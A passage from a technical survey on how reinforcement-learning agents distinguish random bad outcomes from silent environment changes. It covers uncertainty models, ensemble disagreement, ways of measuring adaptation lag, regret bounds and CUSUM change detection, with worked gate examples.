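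To test this, the researchers made timely switches rarer in the original games. When the hammer appeared in 1 of 23 decisions after two failures, the model learned to switch in 9 of 10 training runs with small groups. When it appeared in at most 1 of 232, the model learned to switch in none of 90 runs. In those 90 runs, reward training reduced the model's already small probability of choosing the hammer by a quarter to a half. Further training may therefore make an agent less likely to switch if its early training rarely included a well-timed switch.

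More training can overcome the obstacle. Before each run, the researchers calculated how many groups should contain at least one winning switch. Runs with about 35 expected groups of this kind had even odds of success. With four to eight times the original amount of training, 15 of 20 runs learned the switch at the 1-in-232 level. Learning was nearly all or nothing. Of 210 runs across the levels of rarity, 138 learned to switch for none of the nine test rules and 53 for all nine.

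These results all come from a puzzle world with a vocabulary of 108 words, and the largest model had 85 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. The threshold of 35 groups is specific to that setting. The researchers also looked at single decisions by OLMo-3-7B, a language model with real pre-training. After one failure, its final version switched tools 95 per cent of the time when its preference for the usual tool was weak and 74 per cent when it was strong. But it won only 60 per cent of ordinary games, mostly because it gave invalid replies, so the researchers could not repeat the reward training on it.

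### Expected and unexpected uncertainty

The prior and the failure rate were known in the puzzle, but most agents have to estimate how unreliable their environment normally is while also watching for changes in it. Yu and Dayan (2005), in *Uncertainty, Neuromodulation, and Attention*, distinguish expected from unexpected uncertainty. Expected uncertainty comes from the known unreliability of a familiar environment, such as the usual share of wrong weather forecasts. Unexpected uncertainty arises when the environment changes so much that observations strongly violate expectations, as when El Niño sets in and the forecasts become much worse.

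In their model task, several coloured arrows appear before a target, and one colour predicts which side the target will be on. The prediction is sometimes wrong, and every so often a different colour becomes the useful one without notice. The simulated learner keeps two numbers. A is its estimate of how often the trusted colour misleads, and N is its doubt about whether that colour is still the right one. It should conclude that the context has changed when

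N > A/(0.5 + A)

A doubt of 0.02 is enough for the learner to accept a change if the colour misleads 1 per cent of the time, but the doubt has to exceed 0.375 if the colour misleads 30 per cent of the time. A learner in a noisy environment should therefore need more evidence before it accepts a change. *How uncertain are you?*, a study of people's pupil size as they learned reversed rules, likewise suggests that high expected uncertainty makes true changes harder to detect.

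Yu and Dayan simulated what happens when one of the two signals is too weak, using 600 trials with silent changes after trials 200 and 400. With N cut by half, the learner detected the first change late and did not respond to the second. Its A rose gradually because it attributed the surprising results to an unreliable arrow. A higher A also raises the threshold for accepting a change, which can make this mistake harder to correct. With A cut by half, the learner overreacted to ordinary misleading arrows and raised frequent false alarms.

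Yu and Dayan propose that the brain uses acetylcholine to represent A and norepinephrine to represent N, but the statistical argument doesn't depend on the chemistry. They also admit that the line between the two kinds of uncertainty is blurred. An agent with a richer model can come to expect changes that would once have surprised it. The ideal player in the chest puzzle, for example, knows from the start that 5 per cent of rules change.

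### Stochasticity and volatility

Piray and Daw (2021), in *A model for learning based on the joint estimation of stochasticity*, treat the same problem for quantities that vary continuously. Stochasticity, s, is the variance of the random noise in each outcome. Volatility, v, is the variance of the step-by-step changes in the true value that the learner is trying to estimate. If the learner knows both, the best way to update its estimate m after an outcome o is

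m ← m + α(o − m), with α = (w + v)/(w + v + s)

where w is the learner's current uncertainty about the true value. The learning rate α is the share of each surprise that goes into the new estimate. Volatility raises it, because old outcomes go out of date, and stochasticity lowers it, because each new outcome is less informative.

Piray and Daw's simulations use volatilities of 0.5 and 1.5 and stochasticities of 1 and 3. For a learner that knows these values, the learning rate in the formula settles at the following levels.

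| | Stochasticity 1 | Stochasticity 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Volatility 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| Volatility 1.5 | 0.69 | 0.50 |

Two of the rates are the same because the long-run rate depends only on the ratio of volatility to stochasticity. An algorithm with a fixed learning rate in effect assumes that this ratio never changes.

A learner that knows neither the volatility nor the stochasticity has a harder problem, because both make outcomes more variable. It can still tell them apart by the order of the outcomes, since volatility makes consecutive outcomes more alike and stochasticity makes them less alike. For example, if the two gates swap with probability 0.01 at each step, the left gate opens half the time in the long run. A gate that opened on a coin toss would have the same average and variance, but the correlation between one outcome and the next would be zero, compared with about 0.35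 for the swapping gate.

Piray and Daw removed the estimates of stochasticity and volatility from their simulated learner, one at a time. Without the stochasticity estimate, the learner attributed all noise to change, so it raised its learning rate when outcomes became noisier. Without the volatility estimate, it attributed change to noise, so it lowered its learning rate when the true value changed faster. In both cases, the learner adjusted its learning rate in the wrong direction.

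Their full model also explains a well-known result in animal learning. After rewards end, animals keep responding for longer to a cue that led to a reward only some of the time than to one that always did. In the model, intermittent rewards raise the learner's estimate of stochasticity, so it gives up its old expectation more slowly.

People vary in how well they tell bad luck from a changed environment. In *Dissociating volatility and stochasticity reveals transdiagnostic computational signatures of psychopathology*, Fang and Piray (2026) asked 2,532 people to catch coins from a hidden bird, and independently varied the bird's movement (change) and the wind (noise). On average, people learned faster when the bird moved more and slower when the wind was stronger, but 349 of them treated noise as change and 315 treated change as noise. Unlike Fang and Piray's participants, those in *Humans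 adapt rationally to approximate estimates of uncertainty* on average used higher learning rates when noise increased. Fang and Piray had told their participants that the bird and the wind were separate sources of uncertainty, which may explain some of the difference.

### Disagreement among models

Agents that learn a model of their environment may have another way to separate noise from change. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) distinguishes epistemic uncertainty, which comes from ignorance of the environment's dynamics, from aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from randomness in the environment. The title refers to a classic failure of agents that seek out whatever they cannot predict. They may keep watching a television that shows random static, because the static never becomes predictable.

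An ensemble is a group of models that learn the same task from different starting weights or different samples of the data. Its disagreement is the spread of their predictions:

U = (1/M) Σₘ ‖ŝₘ − s̄‖²

Here ŝₘ is the next state that model m predicts and s̄ is the average prediction of all M models. After enough experience of regime A, every model should predict that the left gate opens with probability 0.8, so an unlucky outcome does not make their predictions diverge. In situations that the training data barely cover, nothing forces the predictions together, and the spread usually grows. *Benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro, 2021) compared three ways of using uncertainty to recognise unfamiliar conditions, and ensembles performed best.

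Disagreement between the models can miss a silent change because its formula does not include the observed outcome. Disagreement rises when inputs are unfamiliar, and a silent change may produce only familiar ones. After the gates swap, the screen and the agent's action are the same as before, so models that have stopped learning still predict 0.8, and their disagreement stays low while the agent loses most of its reward.

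This undermines an argument in *Safe Domain Randomization via Uncertainty-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection and Policy Adaptation* (2025), which treats low disagreement on data from a new environment as evidence that its dynamics resemble those in training. The method trains the ensemble to disagree on unfamiliar data, but this cannot help if the states and actions are familiar. Disagreement is more useful when changed rules push the agent into new states, as when stronger gravity tips a pole to an unusual angle. Disagreement may also rise if the models keep learning and the new data conflict with the old.

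Prediction error takes the outcome into account, but a large error may only mean that the environment is hard to predict. *OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) describes a detector called PEDM that reduces this problem. Each model in an ensemble samples several possible next states, and the detector measures the distance from the observed state to the nearest sample. An outcome that often occurs by chance will usually be close to one of the samples, so it does not produce a large error.

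Even this method fails in the gate example if it scores each step separately. A shut left gate is an ordinary outcome in regime A, so the models will usually include it among their samples. It will therefore score as normal in regime B too, where only its frequency is different. Detecting that difference requires combining the results of many steps, as formal change detectors do.

### The price of smoothing

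A simple way to use persistence is to smooth a warning signal so that brief spikes have little effect. Li, in *RSCA*, used ensemble disagreement to decide when a simulated agent should hand over from a fast learned policy to a slower planner. At each step, the probability g of using the planner is

gₜ = βgₜ₋₁ + (1 − β)σ(k(Uₜ − τ))

The function σ turns the disagreement U into a number between 0 and 1, depending on whether U is below or above a threshold τ, and k sets how sharply the number changes around τ. Only the present step matters when β = 0, while nine-tenths of the previous value carries over when β = 0.9.

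Li tested both settings on the task of balancing a pole on a cart. Li added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.3 to the observations that the ensemble received, but the agent chose its actions from the true state. Without smoothing, the agent switched between policy and planner an average of 25.1 times per episode, compared with 1.0 times when β = 0.9. The number of switches without smoothing varied widely, with a standard deviation of 101.2 at low gravity, so a few extreme episodes may account for much of the 25.1 average.

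Smoothing also delayed the response to a real change by 5 to 10 steps, which is roughly consistent with the formula. If disagreement jumps and stays high, g rises from 0 to 1 − 0.9ⁿ after n steps and passes 0.5 on the seventh step.

Li gives two figures for the failures this delay causes, so its effect is unclear. One part of the paper reports about 3 per cent more failures when gravity exceeds 14 m/s². Another reports that at 15 m/s² failures occurred in 20 per cent of cases with smoothing and in none without it, and the list of limitations repeats the 20 per cent. Both could be right if the failures were concentrated at the top of the range, but Li does not reconcile them.

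The noise in this test came from the ensemble's observations, while the effects of actions were not random. The test therefore shows that smoothing steadies a noisy signal, but not that the system can tell an unlucky outcome from a changed rule. Li says that the method has no benefit when uncertainty is purely aleatoric. Li recommends a β of at least 0.8 for noisy conditions and at most 0.3 for sharp changes without noise. To choose between these settings, a designer needs to know in advance which kind of failure to expect.

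### A control that attributes the failure

In a simulator, researchers can separate bad luck from a changed environment. Piray and Daw, and later Fang and Piray, varied volatility and stochasticity independently to see how learners respond to each. For an equivalent test of a frozen policy, researchers can run both the policy and an oracle in the old and new regimes, each with low and high noise.

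At the gates, low noise can mean that the better gate opens with probability 0.8 and the worse one with probability 0.2. High noise can mean that these probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4. The left gate is better under the old rules and the right gate is better under the new ones. More noise technically also changes the regime, but it doesn't change the best action. The table shows average rewards per step.

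| Rules | Noise | Always-left policy | Oracle | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | Low | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Old | High | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 |
| New | Low | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| New | High | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.2 |

The oracle's loss measures how much reward has become unattainable, and the gap between the oracle and the policy measures the harm from acting on the wrong rules. With old rules and high noise, the policy and the oracle both lose 0.2 per step, so no other policy would do better. With new rules and low noise, the oracle loses nothing, so the policy's entire loss of 0.6 comes from acting on the wrong rules. When both change, the policy loses 0.4, half from noise and half from acting on the wrong rules. Under the new rules, the policy loses less when noise is high because noise narrows the difference in reward between the gates, which makes choosing the wrong one less harmful. Someone who looked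 only at the policy's rewards might wrongly conclude that noise had made it more robust.

Each run has to be long enough to average out luck. With 200 steps per run, the standard error of the difference between two averages is about 0.05 under high noise, so a true gap of 0.2 should be easy to detect.

Giving the old and new regimes the same random numbers also helps. In *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew take a similar precaution when testing detectors, comparing each disturbed run with an undisturbed run that has the same random seed, at the same time step. Without this comparison, 8 of their 15 detectors appeared to find a change in runs that had none.

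Twin runs can even show which individual failures the swap caused. Suppose a simulator draws a random number between 0 and 1 at each step, and the left gate opens if the number is below 0.8 in regime A or below 0.2 in regime B. If the number is above 0.8, the gate stays shut in both regimes. A quarter of the always-left agent's failures in regime B are of this kind and would have happened without the swap. The swap caused the other three-quarters.

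A deployed agent cannot use this control, because it has no twin in the old regime and no oracle. Even in a simulator, researchers may be unable to calculate the optimal policy for a complex task. They can instead train a new policy in each condition, but the results of Bono and colleagues show that an agent trained in a noisy game can fall short of what is possible there. If the new policy falls short, the gap will understate the harm from the rule change.

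## How adaptation lag is measured

Comparing a policy with an oracle shows how much reward the policy loses by acting on the wrong rules. If the agent can adapt, the duration of the loss also matters. Adaptation lag is the time from the change point until performance is back within a stated margin of the best attainable in the new regime. An average return can hide this lag. Run and Ding point out that two agents can have similar averages even though one recovers immediately after each change, while the other fails badly for a while and makes up for it between changes.

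### The parts of the lag

If the agent has a monitor that raises an alarm, the lag L has three parts:

L = (t_d − t_c) + (t_b − t_d) + (t_r − t_b)

Here t_c is the change point, t_d is when the monitor registers the change, t_b is when the agent first behaves differently, and t_r is when its performance has recovered. The detection delay is t_d − t_c. After the alarm, the agent may still follow its old policy until an episode ends or a weight update finishes, and this delay is t_b − t_d. The remaining interval, t_r − t_b, is the time the agent needs to get good at the new behaviour.

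Splitting adaptation lag into detection time and relearning time shows where an improvement would help. An agent that takes 10 steps to detect a change and 5,000 to relearn would gain almost nothing from a better detector.

Many agents keep learning without monitoring for changes in their environment, so there is no detection time to measure. For these agents, an experimenter can only measure the time from the environment's change until the agent's behaviour changes, and the time from then until recovery.

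### Four measures of one recovery

Suppose an always-left agent at the two gates meets the swap from regime A to regime B and recovers as follows.

| Steps after the change | What the agent does | Expected reward per step |
|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | Goes left, with no alarm | 0.2 |
| 11–15 | Still goes left while it computes a new policy | 0.2 |
| 16–34 | Goes right more often at each step | Rises by 0.03 per step, from 0.23 to 0.77 |
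| 35 onwards | Goes right 95 per cent of the time | 0.77 |

r_t is the agent's expected reward t steps after the change, and r* is the oracle's, which is 0.8. In an episodic task, the episode's return would replace r_t.

**Recovery time** is the number of steps until the agent reaches a fraction ρ of the oracle's reward and stays there for a further W steps:

L_ρ = the smallest t such that r_u ≥ ρr* for every u from t to t + W

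With ρ = 0.95, the threshold is 0.76, and the agent reaches it at step 34. The detection delay is 10 steps, the wait for changed behaviour is 5, and the rise to the threshold takes 19.

**Reward lost over the recovery** is the area between the oracle's curve and the agent's:

A = Σ (r* − r_t), summed from t = 1 to t = L_ρ

This comes to 14.7, of which the agent loses 6.0 before the alarm, 3.0 while it waits for the new policy and 5.7 during the rise. The rise takes more than half the steps, but the agent loses less reward during it than before the alarm because it already earns more than 0.2 throughout the rise. A developer would therefore look first at the rise to save time, but might start with the detector to save reward.

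**The remaining gap** is what the agent still loses per step once its performance has settled:

g = r* − r_settled

Here it is 0.8 − 0.77 = 0.03.

**Dynamic regret** is the total loss against an oracle that follows every change:

Reg(T) = Σ (r*_t − r_t), summed from t = 1 to t = T

The oracle's reward now has a time index because it can differ between regimes. If regime B lasts 200 steps, the agent's regret is 14.7 from the recovery plus 166 × 0.03 from the remaining steps, or about 19.7. The 0.03 gap matters more in longer regimes. After 490 steps at 0.77, it has added as much regret as the recovery did.

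### When the lag is too long for the regime

Whether a lag of 34 steps is short depends on how long the regime lasts. Take a simpler agent that earns 0.2 for L steps after each swap and 0.8 for the rest of the regime. If every regime lasts D steps and L is no longer than D, its average reward is

[0.2L + 0.8(D − L)]/D = 0.8 − 0.6L/D

With L = 34, this gives 0.74 per step if regimes last 340 steps, 0.5 if they last 68, and 0.29 if they last 40. When L exceeds half of D, adapting earns less than choosing at random, which averages 0.5. An agent that never adapted would also average 0.5, since it would be right in every second regime. When L equals D, the adapting agent is always one regime behind and averages 0.2.

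The agent in the table earns more than this formula predicts, because it regains part of its reward before step 34. If its reward followed the same curve after every swap, the agent would do better than a coin toss in regimes of 51 steps or more.

The result also depends on the regimes being equally long. Suppose the gates swap with probability p at each step, and the agent always makes the choice that was right L steps ago. Its average reward is 0.5 + 0.3(1 − 2p)^L, which never falls below 0.5. With p = 0.01 and a lag of 80 steps, it averages 0.56. If regimes lasted exactly 100 steps, the same lag would reduce the average to 0.32. The averages differ because random switching produces some regimes that last several hundred steps, and these take up a large share of the total time.

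*Adjustment Speed as a Safety Constraint for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) turns the comparison between lag and available time into a safety rule. Its method forecasts how much the environment will change and checks whether the agent can adapt that much in time, using a recovery threshold calibrated from experiments. If the agent can't, the method may treat future states as unsafe. In tests, this improved safety mainly in short windows around changes. Because the rule depends on a forecast, it offers little protection against changes the forecast misses.

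### Which reference to compare with

The definition of lag compares the agent with an oracle for the new regime, but a common alternative baseline is the agent's own score before the change. *Tracking Drift* (2026) uses this baseline to measure recovery time, the time until performance returns to its earlier level. It also reports the performance lost relative to a run without drift.

The old score is easy to obtain, but it can overstate or understate lag. Suppose that after the swap the better gate opens with probability 0.6 instead of 0.8. An agent that switches at once has no lag against the new oracle, but its score never returns to 0.8. Now suppose a dormant change improves the right gate from 0.2 to 0.9. The always-left agent has a recovery time of zero by its old score, although it loses 0.1 per step against the new oracle for as long as the regime lasts.

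*Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (2022) compares the agent's average return with that of the optimal policy in each phase of an experiment, before and after the environment changes. It calls a method adaptive if its return gets near the optimum in both phases, and doesn't classify methods that fail to do so in the first. Because the test allows "sufficiently long training" in the second phase, it measures whether a method recovers, but not how fast.

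An oracle can be an unfair standard if it ignores the reward lost by switching. In the simulated investment task of *Conservative Meta-Agent Search* (2026), a hidden regime determines which specialist components are useful, and the oracle incurs the same switching costs as the agent. At the gates, suppose that changing gates reduced reward by 3 units. An oracle that switched at every swap would average 0.8 − 3/D, where D is the number of steps in a regime. This is less than the 0.5 from staying put if D is below 10. Ignoring the changes is then the best policy, and an agent that does so has no lag to eliminate.

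In large continuous tasks, the optimum may be unknown. *Tracking Drift* gives this as its reason for not reporting dynamic regret, which would have required a new oracle for every stage of a continuous drift. If a newly trained agent is used in place of the oracle and performs below the optimum, the measured lag will be too short.

### Choosing the margin

In the example of the gates, a small change of margin can decide whether the agent recovers at all.

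| Required share of the oracle's reward | Threshold | Recovery time |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.40 | 22 steps |
| 90% | 0.72 | 33 steps |
| 95% | 0.76 | 34 steps |
| 99% | 0.792 | Never |

In the gates example, a threshold of 50 per cent is lower than the 0.5 that random choice earns, so an agent that acted at random from the first step would count as recovered immediately. It is therefore useful to report what random choice and the unchanged policy would earn, along with several margins or the whole curve.

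### Smoothing and averaging

Each step at the gates gives a reward of 0 or 1, so researchers have to average over many steps to estimate whether the agent's expected reward has reached 0.76. A running average over the last 20 steps has a standard error of about 0.09 even after the agent has settled, so it may cross the threshold by chance.

Smoothing also adds a delay. In the example, a 20-step running average of the expected rewards doesn't reach 0.76 until step 50, because it still includes steps from before the recovery. This adds 16 steps to the measured lag. In a simulator, researchers can avoid smoothing over time by repeating the change many times and averaging the runs at each step after the change. With 1,000 runs, the standard error falls to about 0.013.

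Averaging over runs can cause a different mistake. If half of the runs recover abruptly at step 10 and the other half at step 50, the averaged curve shows a partial recovery at step 10 and reaches the oracle's level only at step 50. The mean recovery time is 30 steps, but the curve doesn't change at step 30. Someone who sees only the averaged curve could conclude that each agent recovers in two stages, when each recovers in a single jump.

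Coarse averages lose even more information about adaptation lag. In the MiniGrid tests of Wang and colleagues, the key that opens a locked door silently changes from blue to green after episode 20 of each 40-episode stream. They report success rates before and after the switch. An agent that failed in the first 10 episodes after the switch and succeeded in the next 10 would score 50 per cent for that period, and so would one that succeeded in every other episode and never improved.

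### Runs that never recover

Some runs end before the agent recovers. Recovery time in these runs is censored, meaning researchers know only that it is longer than the time between the environment change and the end of the run. Leaving these runs out makes unreliable agents appear to recover faster than they do.

For example, suppose one agent recovers after 40 steps in all of 10 runs. Another recovers after 20 steps in four runs and hasn't recovered by step 200 in the other six. If the six failed runs are excluded, the second agent's average lag is 20 steps, so it seems twice as fast as the first. If they are included, its median lag is more than 200 steps. Counting each failure as 200 steps gives an average of 128, which is too low if the agent would have needed longer.

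Researchers can fairly exclude runs that never learned the original task, because those runs had no working policy for the change to disrupt. But excluding runs that failed after the change removes the failures the experiment is meant to find.

### Steps, episodes and hours

The measured lag can also depend on whether time is counted in episodes or steps. If a successful episode takes 50 steps and a failed one runs to a limit of 200, five failed episodes contain as many steps as 20 successful ones. An agent that fails a few long episodes may therefore seem to adapt quickly when measured in episodes but slowly when measured in steps.

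*Adapting the Behavior of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Changing Action Spaces* (2026) reports that its method, MORPHIN, learned 1.7 times as efficiently as standard Q-learning on a grid task, measured in total steps. Counting steps makes sense if interactions must be kept to a minimum, but it leaves out the time an agent spends computing between them, when a real environment may keep changing.

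Lee, Ding and colleagues (2023) argue in *Tempo Adaptation in Non-stationary Reinforcement Learning* that real environments change with wall-clock time, whereas earlier methods counted progress in episodes. Their agent has a fixed number of episodes and chooses when to hold them. A longer gap between episodes leaves more time for training but lets the environment move further from the data the agent trained on. To balance these effects, their method chooses the times that minimise an upper bound on dynamic regret. A robot that needs 34 one-second steps and 10 minutes of computation to recover has a lag of over 10 minutes by the clock, even though the step count is the same as in the gate example.

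### Why speed needs a false-alarm rate

Any monitor can shorten its detection delay by raising alarms more readily. Suppose the always-left agent's monitor raises an alarm after a certain number of shut gates in a row. The table shows the average time to an alarm in each regime, counting only shut gates since the change or the last alarm.

| Shut gates in a row | Average delay after a swap to regime B | Average time between false alarms in regime A |
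|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.25 steps | 5 steps |
| 3 | 4.8 steps | 155 steps |
| 5 | 10.3 steps | 3,905 steps |

The monitor that reacts to a single failure has the shortest delay of the three, but it would be useless in practice. A given false-alarm rate limits how short the delay can be, so two detectors can be compared only when both the delay and the false-alarm rate are known for each.

How much reward a false alarm loses depends on what the agent does next. When MORPHIN detects a change, it resets its exploration rate towards 1 and goes back to acting almost at random. If each alarm at the gates led to 20 steps of random choice, the agent would lose 6 units of reward per false alarm. This would reduce the average reward in regime A by about 0.03 per step with an alarm after three failures, and by less than 0.002 with an alarm after five. But waiting for five failures delays the detection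 of a real swap by about 5 steps, which loses about 3 units of reward each time. The longer wait is therefore better unless swaps are frequent.

### NovGrid and Balloch's measures

NovGrid is a set of grid worlds designed to measure how agents respond to sudden changes, or "novelties", that they can discover only by experience. In one, a yellow key opens the door before the change and a blue key opens it afterwards. In another, lava that used to end the episode becomes safe to walk on. Balloch (2024), in *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change*, used such tasks to compare 11 exploration algorithms, with these measures:

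- *Adaptive efficiency* is the number of steps from the change until the agent's performance converges on the new task. Lower is better.
- *Final adaptive performance* is the highest episode reward that the agent reaches after the change.
- *Transfer area under the curve* adds the agent's final reward on the old task to the area under its reward curve on the new one.

Adaptive efficiency is similar to recovery time, but it has to be read together with final performance because an agent can converge on a mediocre policy. The area measure combines recovery speed and performance in a single number. It also includes the final reward on the old task, so an agent can score higher if it learned that task well.

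Balloch calculated adaptive efficiency only from runs that converged on both tasks. Taken alone, this measure would favour algorithms that either recover quickly or don't recover at all, because it leaves out the failed runs. A separate table reports how often each algorithm converged on the new task after converging on the old one. The area measure is stricter because it includes runs that failed to converge on the new task and excludes only those that failed to converge on the old one.

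In the changed-key task, the NoisyNets algorithm did well on both adaptive efficiency and the area measure. The safe-lava task shows why the old score is a poor reference. Some algorithms found the shortcut across the lava and exceeded their earlier performance. Others never found it, but showed no drop from their old scores even though they had failed to adapt.

### Regime awareness and MORPHEUS

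Some evaluation proposals cover more than recovery speed. Kriuk (2026), in *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence*, includes regime awareness among four axes for judging adaptive systems. This requires a system to recognise and respond to qualitative changes in its data, tasks, resources or feedback without being told about them. A further criterion is that any loss of performance on earlier tasks caused by adapting must stay within a limit the system can establish and report.

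The monograph's main score, the adaptivity index, is a weighted average of how far a system chooses its own settings instead of relying on a person. MORPHIN would lose points because its researchers chose its detector settings by experiment to suit each environment's reward scale. The index can't replace a measure of lag because it doesn't include time. Two systems that chose all their own settings would both score 1, even if one recovered in 10 steps and the other in 10,000.

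MORPHEUS, a benchmark by the company Skyfall AI, measures how quickly agents adapt in simulated business operations that never reset, so early mistakes can affect later conditions. A controller changes the demand and the rate of failures at fixed times, independently of the agent's training updates, and the agent gets no label for the new conditions. The main metric, adaptation speed, counts the steps until the running average of reward reaches half of an upper bound on performance. The other five metrics are reward in each configuration, forgetting, recovery time, stability and the gap from that upper bound.

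The bound is 0.5 under the default reward weights, so the threshold is 0.25. The bound assumes no failures, but the simulator injects them at preset rates of 5 to 30 per cent, so part of the measured gap may be impossible for any agent to close.

The four methods tested all started from the same fine-tuned language model. PPO has no special mechanism for continual learning. HER reuses past experience by relabelling its goals, EWC protects weights that mattered for earlier tasks, and LCM infers the hidden conditions from recent data.

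| Task | Highest reward | Best adaptation |
|---|---|---|
| Outbound process, resource allocation | EWC | LCM |
| Outbound process, scheduling | HER | EWC |
| Inbound process, scheduling | HER | LCM |

In all three comparisons, the method with the highest reward was not the one that adapted best. HER had the highest reward in both scheduling tasks, even though it and PPO generally adapted only in the first configuration. Every method had an average performance gap near 1.0, so even those with the highest reward remained far below the bound. Only two of the benchmark's five environments have results so far.

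### What regret bounds guarantee

Theorists usually study dynamic regret instead of recovery time because they can prove bounds on it. A rough calculation shows where the standard rate comes from. In a fixed environment, good learning algorithms have a regret that grows roughly with the square root of the number of steps. If T steps contain N regimes of equal length and the algorithm starts afresh in each, its total regret is about

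N × √(T/N) = √(NT)

This calculation assumes that the algorithm knows when to restart. Wei and Luo (2021), whose work Run and Ding cite among the main regret analyses, proved that an algorithm can achieve the rate without knowing how often or how much the environment will change. For several kinds of decision problem, their bound is of the order

min{√(NT), Δ^(1/3) T^(2/3)}

up to logarithmic factors and constants that depend on the problem. Δ is the total amount of change in rewards and transitions. The second term is useful for gradual drift, where N may be enormous although the environment barely moves at each step.

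Mao and colleagues (2021) bounded the dynamic regret of an algorithm that periodically restarts Q-learning, a method that learns the value of each action in each state. With S states, A actions and episodes of H steps, the regret is at most of the order S^(1/3) A^(1/3) Δ^(1/3) H T^(2/3). They also proved that no algorithm can guarantee regret of a lower order than the same expression with H^(2/3) in place of H. The bounds differ by a factor of H^(1/3), which is 10 for episodes of 1,000 steps.

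Under these bounds, the average loss per step shrinks towards zero if changes become rare enough over time. If regimes keep a fixed average length D, then N = T/D and the first rate gives an average loss proportional to 1/√D. This loss doesn't vanish however long the agent runs, and halving it requires regimes four times as long.

The bounds are much less informative about a single change. One change in 10,000 steps creates two regimes, so the bound is √(2 × 10,000), or about 141, ignoring constants. The agent could go to the wrong gate for about 235 steps in a row after the swap and stay within that bound. It could also lose 0.014 at every step and never fail noticeably. Dynamic regret is the same in both cases, but only the second would be acceptable for a robot that may fall during those 235 steps.

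## How a hidden change is detected, and how long detection takes

How quickly a monitor detects a change depends on how well it uses the outcomes it receives. A monitor that waits for five shut gates in a row uses them poorly, because after a swap to regime B the left gate still opens one time in five, and each opening resets the count to zero, however many failures came before it. Better methods weigh successes against failures.

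### Adding up evidence with CUSUM

The cumulative sum procedure, or CUSUM, which Page introduced in 1954, scores every outcome by how much more likely it is under the new rules than under the old ones. The score is the log-likelihood ratio

ℓ(x) = ln[p_B(x)/p_A(x)]

where p_A(x) and p_B(x) are the probabilities of outcome x in the two regimes. For an agent that goes left, a shut gate is four times as likely in regime B as in regime A, so it scores ln 4, or about 1.39. An open gate is four times less likely and scores −1.39. As Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, explain, the monitor keeps a running total that can't fall below zero:

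W_t = max(0, W_{t−1} + ℓ(x_t))

It raises an alarm when W reaches a threshold b. In units of ln 4, each shut gate adds 1 to W and each open gate subtracts 1, so with a threshold of 5 the alarm comes after five more shut gates than open ones. Here is one possible sequence, with a swap just after step 4.

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
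| Left gate | open | shut | open | open | shut | shut | open | shut | shut | shut | shut |
| Total | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |

The alarm comes seven steps after the swap. At that point, a monitor that needs five failures in a row has counted only four.

Without the reset at zero, the total would fall by an average of 0.6 per step in regime A. After 1,000 steps it would be near −600, and it would need about 1,000 steps of regime B to get back to zero. The last step at which the total was zero is the best single estimate of when the change happened, so an agent can use it to decide which data to discard.

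Setting CUSUM's threshold to b = ln γ guarantees an average of at least γ steps before a false alarm. *Modeling and Quickest Detection of a Rapidly Approaching Object* (2023) gives the standard proof, which uses a sum of likelihood ratios, one for each past step, computed from all the outcomes since that step. While the old rules hold, each ratio averages 1, so the sum grows by an average of 1 per step and takes at least γ steps on average to reach γ. CUSUM's total is the logarithm of the largest of these ratios. That ratio can't exceed the sum, so CUSUM's total takes at least as long to reach ln γ.

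At the gates, the alarm sounds at a net five failures, which is a likelihood ratio of 4⁵, so false alarms are at least 1,024 steps apart on average. The exact average is 2,265 steps. After a swap, the alarm takes an average of 7.8 steps, and the agent loses about 5 units of reward in that time. The 7.8-step average assumes that the total is zero when the change happens, which *Quickest Change Detection* (2012) shows to be the worst case.

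Raising the CUSUM threshold to six gives an average of 9,090 steps between false alarms and a detection delay of 9.4 steps. Waiting for five failures in a row gives an average of 3,905 steps between false alarms and a delay of 10.3 steps, so CUSUM raises fewer false alarms and detects the change sooner.

### The limit on detection speed

For a given false-alarm rate, the shortest possible delay depends on how much evidence each outcome supplies after the change, which the Kullback-Leibler divergence measures:

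D(B‖A) = Σ p_B(x) ln[p_B(x)/p_A(x)], summed over all outcomes x

This is the average log-likelihood ratio per step in the new regime. For the swapped gates it is 0.8 ln 4 − 0.2 ln 4, or 0.83 nats, where a nat is the unit of evidence when the logarithm is natural. If a monitor's false alarms must be at least γ steps apart on average, its worst-case average delay is at least about

ln γ / D(B‖A)

*Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026), which applies the theory to language models, gives a simple reason for this limit. To meet the false-alarm requirement, the monitor must collect ln γ nats of evidence before it stops, and each new outcome supplies D nats on average. For the gates, with γ = 1,024, the limit ln γ/D is 6.93/0.83, or about 8.3 steps. The exact delay is slightly shorter, at 7.8 steps, because the formula is accurate only when false alarms are very rare.

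Page had designed CUSUM by intuition. In 1971, the statistician Gary Lorden proved that CUSUM reaches this limit as false alarms become rarer. According to *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a history of Lorden's work, this was the first optimality result of its kind. Later researchers proved that a slightly modified CUSUM is exactly optimal for Lorden's worst-case measure of delay, at any permitted rate of false alarms.

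Because the limit contains a logarithm, a large reduction in false alarms adds little delay. At the gates, raising the threshold by one net failure makes false alarms about four times rarer and adds 1.7 steps to the delay. *Quickest Change Detection* reports simulations of a related Bayesian test in which reducing the probability of a false alarm from 12 per cent to 0.0006 per cent increased the average delay only from 7 to 28 steps.

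Even rare false alarms become likely over a long run. With an average of 2,265 steps between false alarms, the chance of at least one in 10,000 steps of regime A is about 99 per cent. *Finite-Horizon Quickest Change Detection Balancing Latency with False Alarm Probability* (2025) points out that with any constant threshold, the probability of a false alarm approaches 1 as the run gets longer. It proposes raising the threshold with the logarithm of time to keep the total probability of a false alarm below a chosen level.

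### Why a smaller change can cost more

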